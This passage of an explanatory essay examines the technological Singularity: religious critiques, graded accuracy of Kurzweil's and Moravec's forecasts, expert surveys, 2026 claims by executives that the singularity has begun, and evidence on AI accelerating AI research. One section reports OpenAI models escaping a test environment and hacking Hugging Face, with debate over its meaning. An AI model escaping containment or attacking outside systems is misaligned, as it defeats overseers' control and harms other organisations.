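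Even then nobody would be immortal. If ageing stopped but people still had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying each year, half of them would be dead in about 700 years. Kurzweil proposes keeping backup copies of the mind, though people disagree about whether a copy of you would be you.

Kurzweil's father, a musician, died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil kept his father's papers for decades, and in the 2024 book he describes talking to a chatbot that answered in his father's words. In *The Singularity Is Near* he recounts telling Bill Gates that "we do need a new religion", because a principal role of the old ones had been to "rationalize death".

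Kurzweil nevertheless insisted in the same book that being a Singularitarian was a matter of understanding, not faith. His price data would be the same even if he had no interest in living forever. His forecasts about machine intelligence and human lifespan are also separate, since machines could reach human level in 2029 without anybody living past 120.

### Lanier's political objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, objects mainly to how belief in the singularity affects the people who hold it. In "One Half of a Manifesto" (2000), he attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", a set of beliefs in which people are a kind of computer and machines eventually take over matter and life. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he added that someone who thinks a machine has become intelligent may only have lowered their standard of intelligence.

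Lanier thinks that talk of machines with a destiny of their own hides the people responsible for them. His example in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) is automatic translation. The program relies on huge numbers of translations by people, who get no pay for this use of their work, yet it seems to translate by itself. If we call the program an independent mind, we stop asking who should be paid and who should answer for its mistakes.

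This objection is strong against Vinge's claim that nobody could stop the Singularity and against Kurzweil's treatment of progress as a curve that no individual decision can change. People who believe such claims have less reason to try to change the outcome. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky, who defined a Singularitarian as a person who acts. It also doesn't show that the machines will stay dependent on people, since a translation program built entirely on the work of unpaid translators can still take their jobs.

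### What the resemblance can show

Defenders have sometimes answered, as in an earlier version of the Alignment Forum's entry, that the movement has no dogma, no required mystical beliefs and no punishment for unbelievers. This rebuts the charge that the movement is organised like a church, but Gray and Geraci are talking about its members' hopes.

A better reply is that a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Isaac Newton used biblical prophecy to calculate that the world would not end before 2060, which has no bearing on whether his laws of motion are correct. We have to study machines and research to find out whether better machines will keep designing still better ones.

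The resemblance to religion does matter when people offer the belief itself as evidence. If believers would have hoped for the Singularity whether or not it was coming, their agreement is almost no evidence that it is. We should also check more carefully any step in the argument that gives believers what they want. For example, we can count how many forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes.

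The religious reading is most useful for explaining why the idea attracts people who have never studied the curves. The idea offers them an answer to death and an important part to play. The New Atlantis described a panel at the 2009 Summit where Thiel said that once he had heard of the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world", and Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him not to. The religious reading also helps explain the appeal of 2045. Nothing in Kurzweil's data distinguishes that year, yet in 2011 the Russian businessman Dmitry Itskov came to the Summit to present a project called "Immortality 2045". A date gives people something to prepare for and, if they are young or careful enough, a chance of living to see it.

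Vinge's version fits the religious reading badly, because it promises nobody salvation. In 1993 he named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening one. A critic could reply that the end of the human era is still an apocalypse, even without a heaven afterwards. Vinge was also doubtful about immortality, even if things went well. He wrote that a mind that never grew would after a few thousand years look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the person it had once been.

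## How the dated forecasts have fared

A date also lets readers check a forecast. The table lists the main dated forecasts about machine intelligence and shows how each stands in October 2026.

| Forecaster | Made in | What should happen | When | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1962 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1978 (a guess) | Did not happen |
| Good | 1965 | The same | By 2000, more likely than not | Did not happen |
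| Moravec | 1988 | 10 trillion operations per second in a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Happened by 2004 |
| Moravec | 1988 | The same speed for $1,000 | By 2030 | Happened by 2017 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Not before 2005; four years left |
| Moravec | 1998 | 100 trillion instructions per second for about $1,000 | 2020s | Happened, roughly, in 2025 |
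| Moravec | 1999 | Robots that start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | Not due |
| Kurzweil | 1999, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Not due |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The Singularity | 2045 | Not due |

The forecasts that came true are all about hardware. Of the forecasts about minds, only Good's two have passed their dates, and both failed. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) suggest a reason for this kind of pattern. People are fairly good at predicting the results of "grind" (a lot of hard work and money) because they have seen similar work before, but they are much worse at predicting insights. Publishers can usually say roughly when a video game will be ready, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Faster chips came mostly from grind. A forecaster who predicts a thinking machine on the basis of faster chips has to show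 that no new insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many skip this step.

### Moravec's moving target

Hans Moravec explained how he chose his dates and why he revised them. In the early 1970s he counted the brain's switching operations and concluded that a machine would need about a trillion operations per second, a million times what AI researchers then had. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls thinking in 1974 that an Apollo-scale effort could reach this in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would pay for that, and he thought it would take about twenty years with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the 1980s he stopped counting on special efforts and asked when ordinary progress would make the hardware cheap.

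He also raised his estimate of what the brain does. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, whose job is fairly well understood:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
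3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion.

In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10 trillion. His target had grown a hundredfold in about 25 years. He checked the new figure against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he rated at a thirtieth of a human brain. The figure fits the match result if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible, but nobody had measured it, so the check adds little support for his figure.

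Moravec's hardware forecasts did very well. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and passed 10 trillion operations per second, six years before the 2010 date he had forecast in 1988 for a supercomputer of that speed. In 2017 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that did about 11 trillion for $699. In 1998 he forecast 100 trillion for about $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, launched in January 2025, does about 105 trillion and had a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. This comparison counts a graphics card's floating-point operation as one of Moravec's instructions and leaves out the rest of the computer, but the result is still remarkably close for a forecast made 27 years earlier.

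Moravec also expected large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, to learn from huge sets of examples. The makers would then copy the results into every robot. Companies now build language models in much the same way.

None of this tests whether 100 trillion instructions per second are enough for a human-like mind. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec predicted that the first robots to rival human intelligence would appear in 2050, running on that much computing power. He allowed at least twenty years after cheap hardware arrived for everything else the robots would need, and that period is just beginning.

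### Vinge's warning sign

Vinge had said that if no Singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. One measure, clock speed, did level off. Intel's desktop processors went from 33 million cycles per second in 1990 to 3.8 billion at the end of 2004, more than a hundredfold increase. Twenty years later the fastest reached 6.2 billion, less than double the 2004 speed.

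The cause was heat. As engineers shrank transistors, they had also been able to lower the voltage, so a faster chip needed no more power for its size. By about 2004 they could not lower it much further, and chips that ran any faster would have overheated. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, and graphics chips came to have thousands of simple ones. Extra processors help only with work that can be divided into parts and done at the same time. Neural networks suit this design very well because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Computation per dollar therefore kept rising, by Kurzweil's own count more than 11,000-fold between 2005 and 2023.

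The sign appeared in clock speeds but not in prices. Vinge proposed that it would appear because people could not automate the design of more complex chips, but it had a different cause.

Vinge made the test harder to apply just as the stall was becoming obvious. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he thought that even without a Singularity, some kinds of hardware would very likely keep improving while others levelled off. His examples were memory and signal-processing logic, which are large structures made of simple parts. A graphics chip fits that description. By this version of the test, hardware after 2005 looks rather like a future without a Singularity, except that AI turned out to need those simple, repetitive circuits.

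The notes Vinge added in 2003 to his original paper, reprinted as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), provide a better test. By then he thought the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might never organise powerful hardware into anything superhuman. He half-seriously proposed a law that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each tenfold increase in hardware adds the same fixed amount. He suggested watching progress in large software projects and in applying biological ideas to massively parallel systems. Neural networks running on graphics chips, an example of the second, have improved enormously. In the notes, he still called his range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable.

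### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil thinks his most important predictions may be the ones implicit in his graphs. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, described the growth in computation per dollar as "perfectly smooth, doubly exponential". His formula from 2005 lets us check this for a recent year. For 2025, it gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 should buy:

(2025 − 1900)/100 = 1.25

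(20.40/6.00)^1.25 = 4.617

S = 10^(6.00 × 4.617 − 11.00) = 10^16.70, or about 5 × 10¹⁶

In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 at $999. At ordinary 32-bit precision it does about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the formula's figure is about 900 times too high. The formula had predicted that this speed would be reached in 2016.

A more favorable comparison uses the card's top speed for AI work, which Nvidia gives as 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The formula is then only 28 times too high and about four years early. But those operations use four-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, and Nvidia's figure assumes that the chip can skip half of them because they are zeros. Counting each operation as a full calculation makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. Kurzweil works in constant dollars, and adjusting for inflation since 2000 would roughly halve both gaps,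 which still leaves the formula somewhere between 15 and 500 times too high.

The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) also compared a forecast with a real machine. Kurzweil had expected a computer costing about $6,000 to do 20 million billion calculations per second by 2019. The post compared this with an iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and did 11 trillion. The iMac Pro was an unfair choice, because the $699 graphics card of 2017 was just as fast. But even eight of those cards, which would have cost less than $6,000 in total, would have been about 220 times too slow.

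Moravec and Kurzweil looked at much the same history of falling computing prices, but Moravec's forecast was far more accurate. He assumed that prices would fall no faster than they had in the late 1990s, although he saw hints of further acceleration. Kurzweil's formula assumed that the acceleration would continue, and it did not.

### What falls due in 2029

A forecast of human-level AI is harder to check than a forecast of a price, and Kurzweil has described human-level AI in more than one way. In 2005 he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. He has also often made a broader claim, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that AI will match any person at anything by 2029. These standards are very different, since a machine could hold a convincing conversation without being able to run a laboratory or repair a roof.

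In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules call for three judges, each of whom interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must fool at least two judges and rank as highly for humanness as at least two of the people. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports on a much easier test, in which people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine and then said which was which. The participants took OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, for the human 73% of the time.

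The bet has rules that will settle this part of the forecast, but the wider claim has none, so people may still be arguing about it in 2030.

### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, lists many predictions for 2009 and 2019, mostly about everyday technology. Several people have graded the predictions for accuracy, with very different results.

| Marked by | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
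|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

In October 2010 Kurzweil judged 115 of his predictions for 2009 entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", a success rate of 86% by his own count. He called 17 partially correct and only three wrong. But The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of Forbes had found most of the predictions wrong. Knapp's examples included a prediction of continued economic expansion for 2009, a year of deep recession.

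Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a more careful check, *Assessing Kurzweil*, in January 2013. He split the text into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, false, weakly false or impossible to decide. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, making 531 assessments in total. One marked all 172 statements and another only ten. Each worked through the list in a different random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones.

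Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a prediction, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. They were not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt, but they were to count a prediction for 2009 as true if it came true by 2011. A separate group of volunteers, who earned points on a website called Youtopia, made another 204 assessments and judged the predictions more harshly.

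Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements, and 24 of the volunteers assessed all of them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements. They marked all five false, and most concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images convincing enough to make you think the other person was in the room. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second, an impressive prediction for 1999, was that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost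 everything they did.

### Why the scores differ

Part of the difference comes from how the predictions are counted. In an earlier review, described in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum), Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He later counted 147, and Armstrong counted 172. How the text is divided affects the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. Counted as two predictions, this scores 50%, but as a single prediction about where roads would be intelligent, it is wrong.

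How the wording is interpreted matters more. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins, but few readers in 1999 would have taken "embedded" to mean carried in a pocket. He also defended his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard by counting cameras and music players as portable computers. His case here is better because the original sentence described devices that make phone calls and give directions, among other things, and phones were losing their keyboards when he wrote his defense.

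Kurzweil and the volunteers also treated lateness differently. Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was only a few years away, because his book made its forecasts by decade. Armstrong allowed two years' leeway on the 2009 predictions but asked his later volunteers to judge the 2019 predictions by that year alone. This affected Kurzweil's prediction that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, which was false in 2019 but became true in 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology had been ready for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

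Both scores may be biased. Kurzweil was marking his own predictions, and the volunteers knew the predictions were his, because Armstrong thought this would be hard to hide (he says so in a comment on *Checking Kurzweil's track record*). Some volunteers may also have been unaware of products that existed. But I doubt that ignorance or dislike explains most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the volunteers' 42%. Kurzweil's looser reading of the wording seems a likelier cause.

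None of the scores measures how hard the predictions were. Armstrong's instructions did not penalize obvious predictions, and nobody knows how a well-informed person with no theory of accelerating returns would have done on the same list.

If Kurzweil's errors are mainly errors of timing, his forecasts can be corrected by moving the dates. If everything comes ten years late, the 2019 list should be mostly true in 2029, and human-level AI, which he forecast in 1999 for 2029, should arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expected, the list should come true in 2039 and human-level AI should arrive in 2059. But his errors vary by field. A reader's comment on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that he did worst on hardware and biology, expecting for instance that chips would be made of carbon nanotubes. He did much better on software such as speech recognition and machine translation,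 and he expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, though few people in 1999 would have agreed. Human-level AI is largely a software forecast, so his poor overall score is weaker evidence against it.

### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

Kevin Kelly proposed in 2007 that people who predict AI tend to expect it just before their own deaths, in time to save them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

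The forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which contradicts Kelly's law that forecasts cluster near the end of the forecaster's life. Wishful thinking may still have influenced the forecasts, because someone who hopes that AI will rescue them would be happy with any date in their lifetime, and the test counted only dates near the end of it. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. Good lived until 2009, past the date he had forecast. Vinge died in March 2024, more than six years before the end of his forecast window.

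Armstrong and Sotala did find that forecasters favour dates 16 to 25 years ahead. Such a date is close enough to make the work seem important, but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. Of the 95 predictions, 34 fell in this range, and 15 older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Good's 1962 guess was 16 years ahead. The midpoint of Vinge's range was 24 years ahead, as was 2029 when Kurzweil restated it in 2005.

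The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on expert authority. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

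Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields. Of those from researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% gave dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists and 27% for other AI researchers. The groups do differ, and the researchers working on human-level AI were the most optimistic, though the numbers in each group are small. The correction does not affect the preference for dates about twenty years away, because that preference appears in the predictions as a whole.

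Unlike forecasts that always put the date twenty years away, Kurzweil's has stayed at 2029 while the time remaining has shrunk from thirty years to three.

### What other forecasters expect

No major survey asks when the Singularity will happen. They ask about particular abilities, and the answers depend heavily on which abilities.

| Forecasters | Asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
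| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2026 | AI beats a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters (the same) | 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 |

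The first two rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), for which Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two events should happen at about the same time, but the researchers' answers put them 69 years apart. Many of the researchers can't have had a settled view. The forecast for the first event had also changed a lot in a short time, from 2060 in the 2022 survey.

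The Forecasting Research Institute published its figures in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The institute's definition of such AI is close to the stronger version of Kurzweil's claim for 2029. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, their median date is 2050, five years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity itself. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. However, the institute has warned that recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

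Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, had the earliest dates on its July 2026 list. To count as "weakly general" there, a system has to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of common-sense language, and learn an old video game. The full version adds a two-hour Turing test, expert-level questions in many subjects, programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model car. A machine could do all of this and still fall short of the institute's standard, which helps explain why Metaculus users give dates about twenty years earlier.

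The median forecasts from the AI Impacts researchers, for their first event, and from the institute's experts are both 24 years after the survey, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found forecasters favour. That may be a coincidence, since the researchers' previous answer was 38 years ahead. The Metaculus dates are two and six years ahead, so most of those forecasters should live to see whether they were right.

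## Whether the break has already begun

Kurzweil's dates are still ahead, but since 2025 several leaders of technology companies have said that the Singularity has already started. They mean different things by the word, and only some of them have given checkable evidence.

### The announcements

In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), a blog post of June 10, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that we are "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff has started. He added that the world so far seemed much less weird than it should, since robots weren't yet walking the streets and people still died of disease. His claim was also narrower than it sounded because, as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, he described only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems. Altman distinguished this from a system that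 updates its own code without human help.

Altman was less careful in July 2026, when he told the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that the interview came out on July 25, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express, Altman also said that AI had advanced along an exponential curve, with no single tipping point.

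Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, said in January that "we have entered the singularity" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). He said it again on July 22, in reply to a post about recent AI advances.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to January 1, 2026. That spring, Patrick Collison told an audience that they had opened their event on "day 119 of the singularity" (transcript in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*). The founders repeated the date in a letter to investors on August 19 (Stripe, 2026). They called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and said they had simply seen a large inflection in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start new firms. They had decided to take this "phase change" seriously.

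Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the longest case that the break has already begun. He told the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on October 17 that "the singularity is here". In the speech, which he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defined the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He cited AI systems' proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that run laboratory equipment.

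Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious. In May he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", and Shivam reports that he described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Being in the foothills can mean that the singularity is near but has not begun, so Hassabis's claim is compatible with most of the sceptics' replies.

All these speakers have money at stake. Altman's company was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to media reports, Clark's was too, and TVN24, in *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*, put its valuation in the sale at up to $2 trillion. Stripe says that 88% of the companies on Forbes magazine's list of 50 leading AI firms build on its products. Its letter also announced the company's largest acquisition, of a firm that directs customers' requests to different AI models. Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), noted one conclusion that suited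 the founders, which was that a company best faces such a moment while private. These interests don't make the claims false, but they are a good reason to ignore the bare assertions, including both of Musk's, and look only at the evidence.

### Would Vinge or Kurzweil agree?

Clark quoted Vinge in support, but the sentence he chose begins with a condition, "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", and Clark didn't show that it has been met. He said that AI systems are now better than the vast majority of software engineers, which is a much narrower claim than that they exceed people in general. He also spoke of "first signs" that AI systems may be capable of science at the frontier, and expected the whole pace of science to speed up in the coming years. His evidence is about the present, but the acceleration he calls the Singularity is still mostly a forecast.

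Clark could make a better argument from Vinge's idea of Intelligence Amplification. If people who work closely enough with computers can count as superhumanly intelligent, perhaps a mathematician with a 2026 model already counts. But in 1993 Vinge thought very highly of a PhD with a good workstation, and he didn't think the Singularity had arrived.

The claims fit Kurzweil's definition even less well, because nobody says that people have extended their own brains a millionfold. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts Kurzweil's "unmistakable break" with Altman's gradual change, but Kurzweil's own curve is smooth too. He and Altman agree fairly closely on the shape of the change, but differ over how much has to change before the word "singularity" applies.

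The Collisons' claim is instead about a change in the law of growth, as Hanson's is. It requires the growth to last, but it does not require superhuman minds.

### Marcus and Russell reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the word, as far as he knew. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and argued that AI meets none of them. Technology hasn't grown beyond human control, because people can still switch it off. Nobody has merged with a machine. We can still see some way into the future. No machine far surpasses every person at everything, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Marcus also listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, taken from a bet he had made 18 months earlier, and judged that current systems could do at most two. He doubts that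 the Singularity will come this decade.

Marcus's argument from Good's definition is very hard to answer, and Altman and Clark barely address it. His other arguments are more mixed. He cites employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehired people. This is evidence against the claim that AI can do most jobs, but companies could rehire customer-service staff even while AI was speeding up mathematics. Marcus also made the count of two out of ten himself, before OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model in October. Kahn reports that the papers address more than 370 outstanding problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to check and understand them.

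Marcus and others also disputed what the attack on Hugging Face showed. James Barrat, who has long warned about advanced AI, agreed with Altman and thought AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus answered that people at OpenAI had started the test with the usual safeguards off. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group said the models were still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could shut them down. The incident is a serious security failure and counts against the view that AI is simple to control. But it is weak evidence either way about an intelligence explosion, because a system can escape from a test without being able to design its successor.

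In comments to Business Insider relayed by Shivam, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that he didn't believe the threshold had been met and didn't think Altman believed it either. He pointed out that Altman had said only a month earlier that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If that is still to come, machines can't already be driving their own improvement in Good's sense. Altman could say that he was using the word more loosely, but that would make his claim much less interesting.

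Nick Bostrom, who criticized Vinge in 1998, has more recently seen only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning after training. He also compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where you may not be able to tell from the inside when you cross the horizon. If nobody can tell from the inside, Altman couldn't have known in June 2025 that we had crossed it.

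### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Most of the public measurements come from Anthropic, which reported in June 2026 that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products. A headline in The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure. Clark says the company's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in its first four years.

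Two of Anthropic's tests, which Shivam describes, come closer to research. In one, a model called Mythos Preview had to speed up code for training an AI system. Its average speedup was about 52-fold, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. In the other, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best available. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and Anthropic said its models still fall well short in choosing their own goals.

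These results are impressive, but they don't measure how much faster AI research as a whole is going. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a research project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 55% of its old time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, research would only double in speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that Anthropic's bottleneck is now the people who review what Claude writes.

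Fast progress also does not show that AI is causing it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Shivam puts this length at about four minutes for a model from March 2024 and roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in about two years, but AI companies were also buying far more computing power over the same period. The gaps between Anthropic's main releases shrank from 444 days to 186, then 73, and averaged about 60 in 2026, but a company can also release models more often by putting less into each version, and version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

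*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) describes AI progress as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

AI can speed up AI research even if the gains shrink with each round. In an invented example, 1% better AI produces 0.5% more research, and 1% more research produces 0.8% better AI. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, and the total never exceeds 1.67%. If the product were 1.2, each round would add more than the last. This product plays the same role as k in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile example.

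By a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that the real loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. This is probably the most useful single finding on the question, because the announcements conflate AI's contribution to its own development with a runaway. Clark is right that AI "is contributing to its own development", but this doesn't imply a runaway. Because the calculation is so rough, I wouldn't put much weight on how far below the threshold the loops come out.

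They also warn that AI systems may get better at the benchmarks of AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work. This warning applies to results like the 52-fold speedup, because training code has a clear score that a program can check in minutes, and most jobs have no such score.

The threshold could pass without anybody noticing, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). In the paper's model, progress amplifies itself when the feedback is stronger than the rate at which further progress gets harder, and this can begin before any acceleration is visible. Rapid progress can also happen without self-amplification if researchers are very productive. Improvements that companies share can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single company is, so an AI company that looked only at its own figures could miss the change. A period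 of self-amplification can also end when research becomes too hard.

Neither a burst of new models or mathematical proofs nor a quiet year would show whether a runaway has started. That would require measuring the feedback loop itself, including how much of each improvement reaches the next model and how long a development cycle takes, and the companies hold most of that information.

Anthropic, at least, doesn't claim that the break has begun. In June it described three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes people far more productive while they keep directing the work, or AI fully improves itself. The Decoder reports that the company sees itself on the second path. Four months later its co-founder told the IMF that the Singularity was here, so either he meant something less than full self-improvement or he disagrees with the company.

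### Nordhaus's tests

If the Singularity is a change in economic growth, economists can look for it without settling what intelligence is. The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defined the Singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year, a rate at which it doubles in less than four years.

He argues that computers have become vastly cheaper, but people cannot eat an iPhone's output, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information capital (computers, software and so on) can replace these other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly become the bottleneck and better computers eventually stop mattering, while if it is above 1, the economy shifts towards the input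 that is improving fastest.

In his model, output grows according to

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income. When substitution is easy, α rises towards 1. The economy then consists almost entirely of information capital producing more information capital, and growth speeds up without limit. Nordhaus simulated this with a constant labour force, capital that gets 10% more productive every year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years. Wages also soared, although workers received a tiny share of the total. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes.

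The table gives the six tests, which Nordhaus applied to American data.

| What a coming Singularity should show | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1, too close to tell | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | Slower since 1970 | Failed |
| A rising share of income for capital | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
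| Capital growing faster and faster relative to output | A slowly falling ratio | Failed |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Up, though the share of computers themselves fell | Passed |
| Hidden productivity gains in industries that use computers | No broad sign of them | Failed |

The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who thought that official statistics were missing a surge in productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus replied that if computers were improving faster than the statistics showed, the firms using them should show unexplained gains in productivity, and most did not.

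He also asked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods that technology makes cheaper. Across 89 categories since 1929, spending had shifted very slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

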